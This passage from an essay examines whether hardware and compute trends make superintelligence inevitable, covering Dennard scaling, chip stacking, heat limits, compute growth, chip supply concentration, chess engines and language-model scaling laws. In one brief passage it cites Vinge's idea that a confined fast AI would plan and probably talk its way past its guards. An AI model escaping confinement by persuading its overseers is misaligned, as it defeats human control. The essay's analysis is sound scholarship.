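| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.43 |

Under Dennard scaling, the voltage falls as transistors shrink, so each generation of chips can have twice as many transistors, each of them faster, without running hotter. If the voltage stays fixed, the heat per unit of area doubles with each generation.

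By 2005 the voltage had almost stopped falling. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, traced the problem to the threshold voltage, the level at which a transistor switches on. A little current leaks through even when the transistor is off, and the leak grows exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature, engineers have to raise the threshold by at least 60 thousandths of a volt to cut the leak to a tenth. Shrinking the transistor doesn't lower that minimum, which depends on temperature.

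Designers had also used up their room to raise clock frequency. According to Horowitz and colleagues, frequency had doubled with each generation, much faster than transistors were speeding up, and power per unit of area had risen thirtyfold. Much of the extra frequency came from pipelining, which splits each instruction into shorter steps so that the clock can run faster. In slides from 2005, the computer architect Doug Burger attributed growth of about 17 per cent a year to faster transistors and 18 per cent to pipelining, which compound to about 38 per cent. He described deeper pipelining as "effectively finished".

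The industry was slow to accept that clock speeds had stopped rising. According to Berkeley Lab, roadmaps as late as 2005 projected chips well above 20 gigahertz by 2013, but chips in 2013 ran at around 3 gigahertz. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004. Nvidia's H100, which companies used to train many of the best AI models of 2023 and 2024, runs at slightly under 2 gigahertz.

Engineers turned to parallel processors instead. If running a processor at half speed allows its voltage to fall by 30 per cent, it uses about a quarter of the power. Two such processors can then do the original amount of work with about half the power. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) described this as the industry's way around the limit on single processors, but warned that chips with many processors would soon reach a power limit of their own.

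Parallel processors help only with work that can be divided. If 5 per cent of a job has to happen in sequence, a million processors cannot finish it more than 20 times faster than one. Word processors and many other ordinary programs therefore gained little from the shift to parallel processors. Neural networks happened to gain enormously, because training one consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which thousands of processors can share.

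A 2026 post on the blog Shape of Code, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, argues that without Dennard scaling, adding more and more transistors would eventually have melted the chip. This is right about the decades before 2005. Since then, engineers have kept adding transistors by holding clock speeds steady, switching off idle parts of the chip and paying for better cooling.

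Chipmakers have also used more silicon. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors and its B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, a doubling every 2.1 years, which is almost exactly Moore's rate. But the B200 consists of two large chips side by side, with about 2.6 times the P100's area. The number of transistors per square millimetre rose only about fivefold, a doubling every three and a half years. More than a third of the doublings came from extra silicon, which customers have to pay for.

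### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

Kurzweil's argument doesn't depend on Moore's law lasting. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy, starting in 1900, when computers used gears and punched cards. Electrical relays followed, then vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improved quickly, slowed as it neared its limits and gave way to another, while the overall curve kept rising. He expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limits around 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to replace them, probably with circuits of carbon nanotubes.

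Measured by cost, the curve has kept rising. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled roughly every two and a half years since the early 2010s. Kurzweil was also right that engineers would build upwards, but no new technology has taken over. They built upwards with silicon, in the same factories, while flat chips were still improving.

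The history is weaker evidence for a sixth technology than the graph suggests. It includes only four changes from one technology to the next, and in each of them the successor was already working before its predecessor reached its limits. Bell Labs made a transistor in 1947, when vacuum-tube computers were just starting to appear. Nobody today has a working replacement for silicon that is cheaper per calculation. The graph also describes a technology that Kurzweil knew had kept improving. A similar graph of passenger aircraft would have shown propellers giving way to jets by about 1960 and might have led people to expect something faster next. Airliners now fly at about the same speed as they did then. (Concorde was faster, but airlines retired it in 2003.)

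### Four ways to build upwards

Stacking has gone furthest in flash memory, the storage in phones and data centres. Manufacturers deposit hundreds of thin films on a wafer, alternating between two materials, and then etch deep, narrow holes through the whole pile. They line each hole with a material that traps charge, and a memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting film. One round of patterning makes the holes for all the layers, so extra layers are cheap. Samsung started mass production with 24 layers in 2013, and SK Hynix was producing chips with 321 layers in 2025, so the layer count has doubled about every three years. Stacking makes storage denser and cheaper, but it does not make each cell faster.

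High-bandwidth memory holds the numbers that an AI chip is working on. Manufacturers grind ordinary memory chips until they are thinner than a human hair, drill thousands of vertical holes through them, fill the holes with copper and stack the chips eight, twelve or sixteen high. A packaging company then places several stacks beside the processor on a shared base with very fine wiring.

Stacked memory is fast because it has many wires. Under the HBM4 standard, published in April 2025, each stack has 2,048 data connections that each carry 8 billion bits per second, for a total of 16 trillion bits, or about 2 terabytes, per second. The memory on a gaming graphics card moves about 30 billion bits per second along each wire, nearly four times as many, but it has far fewer wires. Short wires also save energy. At 2 terabytes per second, using one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) less per bit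 reduces power use by 16 watts per stack, or about 130 watts on a processor with eight stacks.

**Bonded logic dies** are finished chips that a manufacturer joins face to face. (A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer.) The manufacturer polishes the two surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together so that the insulating areas stick, and heats them so that the copper pads expand and fuse. Pads 9 micrometres apart allow about 12,000 connections per square millimetre, compared with about 600 for solder bumps 40 micrometres apart.

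AMD sold a desktop processor of this type in 2022, the Ryzen 7 5800X3D, with an extra layer of fast memory on top. Its maximum clock speed was 4.5 gigahertz, compared with 4.7 for the flat version, but it ran many games faster because it spent less time waiting for data. In a later model, AMD moved the memory underneath the processor. This put the hot processor next to the cooler and let AMD raise the clock speed again.

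**Stacked transistors** are still at the research stage. Digital circuits pair two types of transistor, which now sit side by side. In a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, one would sit on top of the other. Engineers would grow both layers on the same wafer and shape them together, because they cannot align two separate wafers precisely enough. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, have all shown working test devices, and industry roadmaps place products in the early 2030s. Stacking each pair would at best halve its area, equivalent to one doubling of density, or two years of Moore's law.

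Commercial chips already use vertical stacking on a smaller scale. TSMC's latest process, which entered volume production in late 2025, uses transistors in which current flows through several thin sheets of silicon, one above another. TSMC advertises 10 to 15 per cent more speed at the same power, or 25 to 30 per cent less power at the same speed.

### The heat limit

Moore noticed in 1965 that flat circuits stay cool because each component is close to a surface through which its heat can escape. A component in the middle of a stack has no such surface nearby, and the heat from every layer has to leave through the same outer surface.

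A modern AI chip uses about 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI. Its two dies have a combined area of 16 square centimetres, so it produces about 62 watts of heat per square centimetre, roughly nine times as much as a ring on an electric cooker. If engineers stacked several layers of the same processor on the same footprint, and the cooling system could still remove only 62 watts per square centimetre, they would have to slow the layers down until the total heat was back within that limit.

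How much a chip gains from stacking layers, if total power is held constant, depends on the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed, power is proportional to frequency, so eight layers have to run at an eighth of the speed and together do no more work than one. If the voltage can fall in proportion to the frequency, power is proportional to the cube of the frequency. Eight layers can then run at half speed, since 8 × (½)³ = 1, and do four times the work of one layer at full speed.

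| Layers | Watts per cm² at full speed | Total work, voltage fixed | Speed per layer, voltage falls | Total work, voltage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 125 | 1 | 79% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 250 | 1 | 63% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 500 | 1 | 50% | 4 |

Real stacks fall in between, because the leakage that ended Dennard scaling also limits how far the voltage can drop. Shorter wires improve the result a little, but heat escapes poorly from the lower layers, which worsens it. Memory largely avoids the problem because only a small fraction of its cells are active at any moment, which is why flash has more than 300 layers while processors have one or two.

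Kurzweil wrote that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry could eventually be up to a hundred million times as powerful as a human brain. He put the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and a current AI chip does about that many simple calculations. A hundred million such chips would need 100 gigawatts, more than all the world's AI data centres used at the end of 2025, and Kurzweil's cube would have to release that heat through six square inches of surface. Air or water could cool it only if each calculation used about one ten-millionth of the energy it uses now. Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 40 per cent more efficient each year. At that rate, the improvement would take nearly fifty years.

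Kurzweil knew about the heat and hoped that reversible computing, which in theory can use almost no energy per step, would solve it. He also pointed out that the brain is three-dimensional and uses only about 20 watts, which is a fair reply to the claim that stacking is impossible in principle. But brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, which fits the rule that a dense stack has to run slowly.

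### Where the growth in training compute comes from

If stacking and shrinking bring only moderate gains, something else must explain why AI developers use so much more compute than they did a few years ago. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

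In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI divided the growth since 2018 into three parts. Because the parts multiply together, their shares of the growth are easiest to compare by taking logarithms, so that a factor of 4 counts as twice a factor of 2.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

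(The three factors multiply to about 3.6, slightly less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because it doesn't have every figure for every model.)

More chips and longer runs, which both cost money, together account for nearly three quarters of the growth in compute. A different calculation using the newer figures gives a similar share. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. If compute grew fivefold a year, each dollar must have bought about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, and spending accounts for 78 per cent of the growth.

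Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has recently risen by 49 per cent a year. At that rate, if developers had kept their budgets at the 2020 level, better chips would still have produced the 10,000-fold increase, but in 23 years instead of about six.

Even the gains from chips are less steady than a yearly average suggests. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar was almost flat from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then grew at about 100 per cent a year as customers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Chip prices also include profit. Google's TPU v6e gave about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best chip in late 2025, partly because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia charges its customers well above that cost. More competition could therefore lower the price of compute without any technical progress.

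Data centres show a similar mixture. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had grown about 2.5-fold a year, half of it from more chips and half from better ones. Since 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown even faster, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity has therefore outgrown power by about 40 per cent a year, which matches the improvement in chips' energy efficiency.

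Some of these sources of growth are close to their limits, as cleverness was in 1975. Developers have made chips faster by using less precise numbers, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. They have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Training runs can't keep getting longer either, because a developer that trains for more than about nine months would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. Once runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless developers bought chips even faster.

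Spending cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for long either. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $150 billion in four years and $22 trillion in eight, more than two thirds of what the American economy produces in a year. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) put the capital spending of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise another 75 per cent in 2026. That is already more than the world invests in producing oil and gas, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

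Developers can still increase their share of the chips that exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. It also estimates that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If the three companies' combined use grew 3.5-fold a year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to 100 per cent in about four years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. Epoch AI concludes that for scaling to continue, the whole compute build-out would have to speed up, which would require "dramatic economic changes".

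### A few suppliers

Chips keep improving only while somebody pays for the next generation, so in Vinge's scenario Moore's law ends for lack of customers. The trend also continued partly because the industry expected it to. From the early 1990s, the industry published shared roadmaps of what each generation should achieve and when, so toolmakers could spend years on a machine expecting customers to be ready for it, and chipmakers could plan factories expecting the tools to arrive.

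Competition drove this progress, as the competition argument predicts, but it also left few competitors. Each generation of chips needed a more expensive factory, and companies dropped out when they could no longer afford one. More than twenty companies made the most advanced logic chips at the start of the century. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do now, and Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the market at about 90 per cent.

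Other steps in the process are just as concentrated. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also does most of the packaging that joins memory to processor. If any of these steps stopped, production of frontier AI chips would soon stop too.

Three-dimensional construction has kept chips improving, but it has also made supply depend on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which is where the shortages were in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging that year, but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced logic dies. AI companies could therefore get more dies by outbidding phone makers, but they could not do the same for packaging,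 because they were already using nearly all of it.

These shortages persisted in 2026. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint and notes that new factories take years to build. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expected the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. In June 2026 the IEA kept its forecast of data centres' electricity demand to 2030 close to its 2025 forecast, despite the surge in spending, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply. The bottlenecks it lists include gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging.

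Shortages like these slow growth but don't stop it, because high prices attract investment. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, according to Epoch AI. A sudden disaster would probably have a similar effect on a larger scale. In 2011, floods closed factories in Thailand, which made a large share of the world's hard disks. Prices jumped and took more than a year to come back down, but the companies rebuilt, and disks went on getting cheaper. Losing TSMC's factories in Taiwan to a war or an earthquake would be much worse, since nobody else could quickly replace them. It might set growth back several years, but somebody would rebuild because buyers would still want the chips.

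A deliberate limit would be different, since governments could prevent the rebuilding. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States control nearly all the essential steps, and the American export controls on China already depend on that concentration. For now, it also makes the chip industry, whose hardware the argument for inevitable superintelligence relies on, one of the easiest in the world to interrupt deliberately. Banning a technology that any country could make for itself would take many more governments.

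### Cheaper chips and better methods

People who think superintelligence is inevitable can reply that none of this matters for long, because the cost of reaching any given level of AI keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year, with a plausible range from a half to a sixth. It puts the yearly improvement in computation per dollar at a factor of 1.35. Together these make a given result about four times cheaper every year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost, five years later:

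| What improves | Cost after five years |
|---|---|
| Chips only | $220 million |
| Methods only | $4 million |
| Both | $0.9 million |

The strongest form of the hardware argument relies mostly on better methods. Even if Moore's law ended tomorrow, a small company would be able to afford a system in five years that costs a billion dollars today.

The reply also holds if nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs. If it needs a million times more than anyone can afford today, and costs fall fourfold a year, that much compute would become affordable in ten years. If it needs a trillion times more, that would take twenty years, so a millionfold error in the estimate would change the date by only a decade.

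But the calculation assumes that both rates continue, and Epoch AI measured them while budgets were growing rapidly. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which need compute, so a freeze on compute would probably slow progress in methods too. Costs also fall most reliably for results that somebody has already achieved, because it is much easier to reproduce an existing model cheaply than to make the first one.

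A fixed limit on AI gets weaker every year as costs fall. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, which would cost nearly $40 billion at 2025 prices. Suppose a treaty banned any training run that needed the whole site, and training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year. After five years, the same result would need about 6,000 H100s, which would still fill a building that inspectors could find. After ten years, it would need about 25, which would fit in a few servers in a basement.

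## Speed and skill: computer chess

Cheaper computing leads to superintelligence only if extra computing makes machines more capable, not just faster at what they already do. People argued about this long before there was much evidence. Chess provided some evidence, because players have precise ratings and there are records of how fast chess machines ran from the 1950s onwards.

### Faster minds and better minds

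In his 1993 paper, Vinge distinguished "weak" from "strong" superhumanity. A weakly superhuman machine thinks as a person does, but much faster. A strongly superhuman one thinks better, in ways he found hard to describe. To show that speed doesn't make thinking better, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce any human insight.

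Vinge thought that even a merely fast mind could be dangerous. A confined mind that thinks a million times faster than its guards has about a year to plan for every half-minute they experience, and will probably talk its way out.

Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 5* describes the three kinds of superintelligence in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that share the work. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. Grace illustrates the difference between speed and collective superintelligence with the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would.

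Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others, since a fast enough team of engineers could design a better mind. This makes the distinction less important in the long run, provided that the fast mind can already do engineering, which a sped-up dog's mind could not.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh used the example of a sped-up dog to argue against the Singularity. He wrote that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. Yampolskiy answered in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that IQ tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher. A faster person would, but a dog would fail the test however long it had. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a better reply, that somebody might copy a human brain in software. Anyone who sped up the copy would start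 with a mind that can already do science.

Walsh also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Pinker put the Singularity in the same class as jet-packs and underwater cities. He was right that a machine needs a method as well as speed. But the hardware argument depends only on methods that work better with more processing, and researchers can measure whether a given method does.

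Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, thought the software needed for human-level AI would come too slowly. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* describes three ways researchers could get it: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these by 2045. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes him and Mark Greaves blaming a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the harder it becomes to understand.

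Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. Nobody has yet scanned a human brain nearly well enough to simulate it. Engineers have had more success by ignoring the brain. The programs that beat the best chess players, for example, don't imitate how those players think.

Kevin Kelly (2017), a founding editor of *Wired*, objected that intelligence is only one factor in progress. A machine could study every past experiment on nuclear fusion and still not know how to build a working reactor, because learning that requires new experiments. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* found Kelly's essay unconvincing and considered it almost certain that machines would surpass people eventually. Kelly's objection and this prediction could both be right, since slow experiments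 delay progress without preventing it.

Vinge had a partial answer to Kelly in 1993. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does because they can try things out in their heads, and a faster mind could try out more. This works only if the mind has an accurate picture of the world. Hutter (2012) noted in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that if a mind speeds up but the world does not, the mind gets less new information for each thought. Speed should therefore help most when the thinker has all the information from the start, as in chess, where the rules are complete and both players can see the whole board.

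### How a chess program looks ahead

A chess program looks at positions that could arise later in the game and estimates who is winning in each. It then works backwards, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. Looking further ahead makes up for crude estimates. For example, a program that only counts pieces will take a pawn even when this loses its queen, unless it looks far enough ahead to find the loss.

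Programmers call one move by one player a ply. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so each extra ply multiplies the number of possible lines by about 35. A program can safely skip most of them. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a different move lets the opponent win a queen. It can reject that move without examining the opponent's other replies. This method, alpha-beta pruning, saves the most work when the program happens to try the best moves first:

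| Plies ahead | All lines | Lines left with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |

Even with ideal pruning, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to search by about six, so a machine has to be about six times faster to search one ply deeper. Modern programs also drop lines that merely look bad, at the risk of missing good moves. Stockfish, a free program, is among the strongest in the world. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, version 18 examines about 780,000 positions from the opening position to reach a nominal depth of 20 plies and 60 million to reach 40. The number grows by only about 24 per cent per ply, but this growth is still exponential.

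In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. IBM's *Deep Blue* attributes the machine's skill to "brute force computing power", which let it evaluate 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4–2 the year before. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, says in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that between the two matches the team made the machine twice as fast but also "added a lot more knowledge about chess".

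### What a doubling of speed is worth

Elo ratings predict the results of chess games. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Stockfish's developers played 1,000 games between two copies of the program, one of which had eight times as much time. That copy won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, so it scored 0.778 per game. This corresponds to a lead of 218 Elo points, since 1/(1 + 10^(−218/400)) = 0.778. Eight times as much time is three doublings, so each doubling was worth about 73 points.

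By comparison, Deep Blue's team expected 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling. The machine's two results against Kasparov differ by the equivalent of about 180 points. Six-game matches are far too short to measure the gap precisely, but it is consistent with Campbell's remark about added knowledge.

The gain from a doubling shrinks as programs get more time. In the 1,000-game match, the slower copy had about a minute for the whole game. The developers' other matches imply a gain of about 130 points per doubling when the slower copy has only ten seconds. In their tests of search depth, looking eight plies ahead instead of seven added about 190 points, while looking 18 ahead instead of 17 added only 52. In the forum discussion *Doubling of time control*, chess programmers extrapolated that a doubling would gain nothing at a rating of about 3,700 to 3,800, because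 every game would be a draw. This was roughly right, as Stockfish 18 has a rating of about 3,830, gains roughly 10 points when it runs on four processor cores instead of two, and draws about nine games in ten.

All these draws hide some of the improvement. In one-minute games, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 72 points from ordinary openings but by 164 from lopsided ones, where draws are rarer. The developers also found that Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time to match Stockfish 17 in ten-second games and 16 times as much in one-minute games, so by this measure the newer version's advantage grows in longer games.

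Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The computing power these programs used grew a hundred-millionfold over that period, and each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or 73 per doubling. The gain per tenfold increase was almost the same for Go, at 246 points. In weather forecasting, a tenfold increase reduced the error in three-day forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

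In each case, steady gains required exponentially more computing, the logarithmic pattern Vinge had half-jokingly suggested. If computing stopped getting cheaper, a chess program would need about 14,000 times the budget to gain another 1,000 points.

Whether these returns are poor depends partly on the scale used to measure them. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Walsh himself pointed out that growth can look exponential on one measure and ordinary on another. Elo is a logarithmic scale. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a player with ten times its opponent's computing power outscores it by 4 to 1, with a hundred times by 16 to 1, and with a thousand times by 65 to 1. Rivals care about beating each other, so each has a reason to keep buying computing power even when the moves improve only slightly, though neither gets ahead if both buy the same amount.

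### Machine or method

Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in chess programs' performance. This probably overstates the effect of computing power. Programmers were improving their methods while computers got faster, so a correlation between speed and rating partly reflects both. Running a program on hardware from a different time can separate the two effects.

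Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, at the speeds of much older computers by limiting how many positions it could examine. At the speed of a 486 desktop PC from 1994, it still played at Kasparov's level. Even a somewhat faster chip, the Pentium 150, examines fewer than 6,000 positions a second when it runs Stockfish, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Better methods had therefore made up for a more than 30,000-fold difference in raw speed. Hippke's own comparison, with ordinary PC programs of the time, gives a smaller factor of 100 to 1,000. (He also allowed the simulated PC a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of in 1994.)

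In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, on a modern computer against Stockfish 14. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so modern hardware did not close the gap, but the size of the gap can't be calculated from a score of zero. He then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021, and found that the older one needed 32 times as much computing to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, good home processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Better methods were therefore worth five doublings of computing, and better hardware about three. Hippke also calculated the split in rating points, and credited methods with 50 to 70 per cent of the gain. He tested only very fast games, so the split may be different at tournament speed.

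Other kinds of software have improved similarly. Gwern, an essayist who collects examples of large software speedups, cites a similar test of programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. In that test, new programs on old computers beat old programs on new computers.

Methods and machines also depend on each other. Stockfish's developers judge small changes by playing tens of thousands of games, which would have taken far too long on 1994 computers. But a better method, once found, also works on old machines. A ban on chess supercomputers in the 1990s would have stopped Deep Blue but not someone running Stockfish 8 on a home PC.

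### Skill at a single game

By 2021 the best chess program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached, a gap that gives it an expected score of about 98 per cent. Yet Deep Blue could not have played draughts even if it had run a million times faster, because its designers had built it only to judge chess positions. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues more generally that excellent performance on one type of task is no reason to assume broad abilities.

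Chess also helps to explain why speed does so little for Vinge's dog. A program that followed every line to the end of the game would play perfectly without any judgement. Chess has something like 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so nobody will ever build such a program, but in principle speed alone could make even a crude chess program perfect. A dog's thinking doesn't lead to human insight however long it continues. So the value of extra speed depends on what a method could achieve with unlimited time, which for Deep Blue's method is only perfect chess.

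A program that learns can also use computing to improve its judgement. Extra speed let Deep Blue search deeper but did not change the chess knowledge its designers had written. A neural network uses computing to adjust its internal numbers as it trains on examples. Stockfish 12, released in 2020, added a small neural network for judging positions. In one of the developers' tests, it gained 174 points over the previous version, while the four updates before it had each gained between 32 and 96.

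AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It then beat the Stockfish of the time while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. DeepMind used the same learning method for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, though it had to train a separate network for each game.

Vinge added in 1993 that a dog's mind might do something different at high speed if someone cleverly rewired it first. Training is a kind of rewiring, and more computing allows more of it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Steven Pinker*, Pinker doubted that the size of a neural network could give it structure and knowledge. Size alone probably can't, but a network also learns from its training data. Each of AlphaZero's networks learned only one game, so we can't tell from their results what more computing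 does for a network that learns from text on every subject.

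## Large language models: whether more compute gives general ability

Unlike AlphaZero's networks, a large language model trains on text about nearly everything, including chess, tax law, chemistry and computer programs. What it learns by predicting that text may be useful in many fields, so language models are the best test so far of the premise that more compute gives more general ability.

### Learning to predict text

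A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score these probabilities. For example, they show the model "I really like", look up the probability it gave to the actual next token, "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The average over many tokens is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

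The network starts with random parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. After each batch of text, a program slightly adjusts every parameter to lower the loss. This stage, called pretraining, takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens uses about 6*ND* operations of compute.

A model can predict some text by learning spelling and grammar. But to predict the last line of a proof, or what a program will print, it has to work out at least roughly what follows from the earlier lines. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from this one simple process.

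### The scaling law

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They had trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that one formula fitted the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the loss on text that the model has not seen.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens.
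- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- *A* and α set how much loss comes from the model being too small.
- *B* and β set how much comes from the model having read too little.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building models too large for their training data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher.

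Their constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published graphs in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and found that the formula did not fit it well. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow. More than 600,000 experiments would have been necessary to justify them, and DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. (Three of the four people who made the correction later founded Mechanize, the company that considers the future of AI already written.)

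| | *E* | *A* | *B* | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Corrected fit, 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

With the corrected constants, the formula can predict how much ten times the compute would have improved Chinchilla. The best way to use that compute is to multiply both parameters and tokens by about √10, or 3.2.

| | Chinchilla | 10 × compute | 100 × compute |
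|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss, *E* | 1.817 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from size, *A*/*N*^α | 0.0815 | 0.0546 | 0.0366 |
| Loss from data, *B*/*D*^β | 0.0752 | 0.0493 | 0.0324 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053 and the second by only 0.035. (The original fit predicted 0.072 for the first, about a third too high.) Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss, so equal improvements take more and more compute, as they do in chess.

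A drop of 0.053 in the loss raises the typical probability that the model gives to the right token only from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. But the gain applies to every token, so over a passage of 1,000 tokens the model gives the actual text a probability nearly 10²³ times higher. Whether that is a lot depends on what new things the model can do at the lower loss, which we can't work out from the formula.

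### Why loss and usefulness come apart

Suppose a job has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the job 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes 82 per cent of the time. A smooth improvement in prediction can therefore look like a sudden new skill, and it is hard to predict which skills will appear when. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss (prediction error) of OpenAI's models falls a little further, but admits that he doesn't know what they will be.

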